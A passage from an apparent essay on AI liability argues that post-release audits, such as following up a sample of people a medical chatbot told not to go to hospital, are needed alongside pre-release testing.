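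Testing before release cannot replace monitoring afterwards. Abbott would let plaintiffs restore strict liability by showing that a system did worse in real use than its maker predicted. If Tesla had predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars caused one every 50 million, it would again be strictly liable. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* similarly recommends mandatory audits that compare AI triage with what happened to patients.

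For a chatbot, such an audit would have to follow up the people it told not to go to hospital, because the missed emergencies are among them. The relaxed design in the example gives that advice to 835,000 people, of whom 2,000 have an emergency. Following up a random sample of 10,000 of the 835,000 would find about 24 misses if everyone replied, enough to notice if an update doubled the rate. People who died or were still in hospital would be the least likely to reply, so the developer would also need access to hospital records or death registers.
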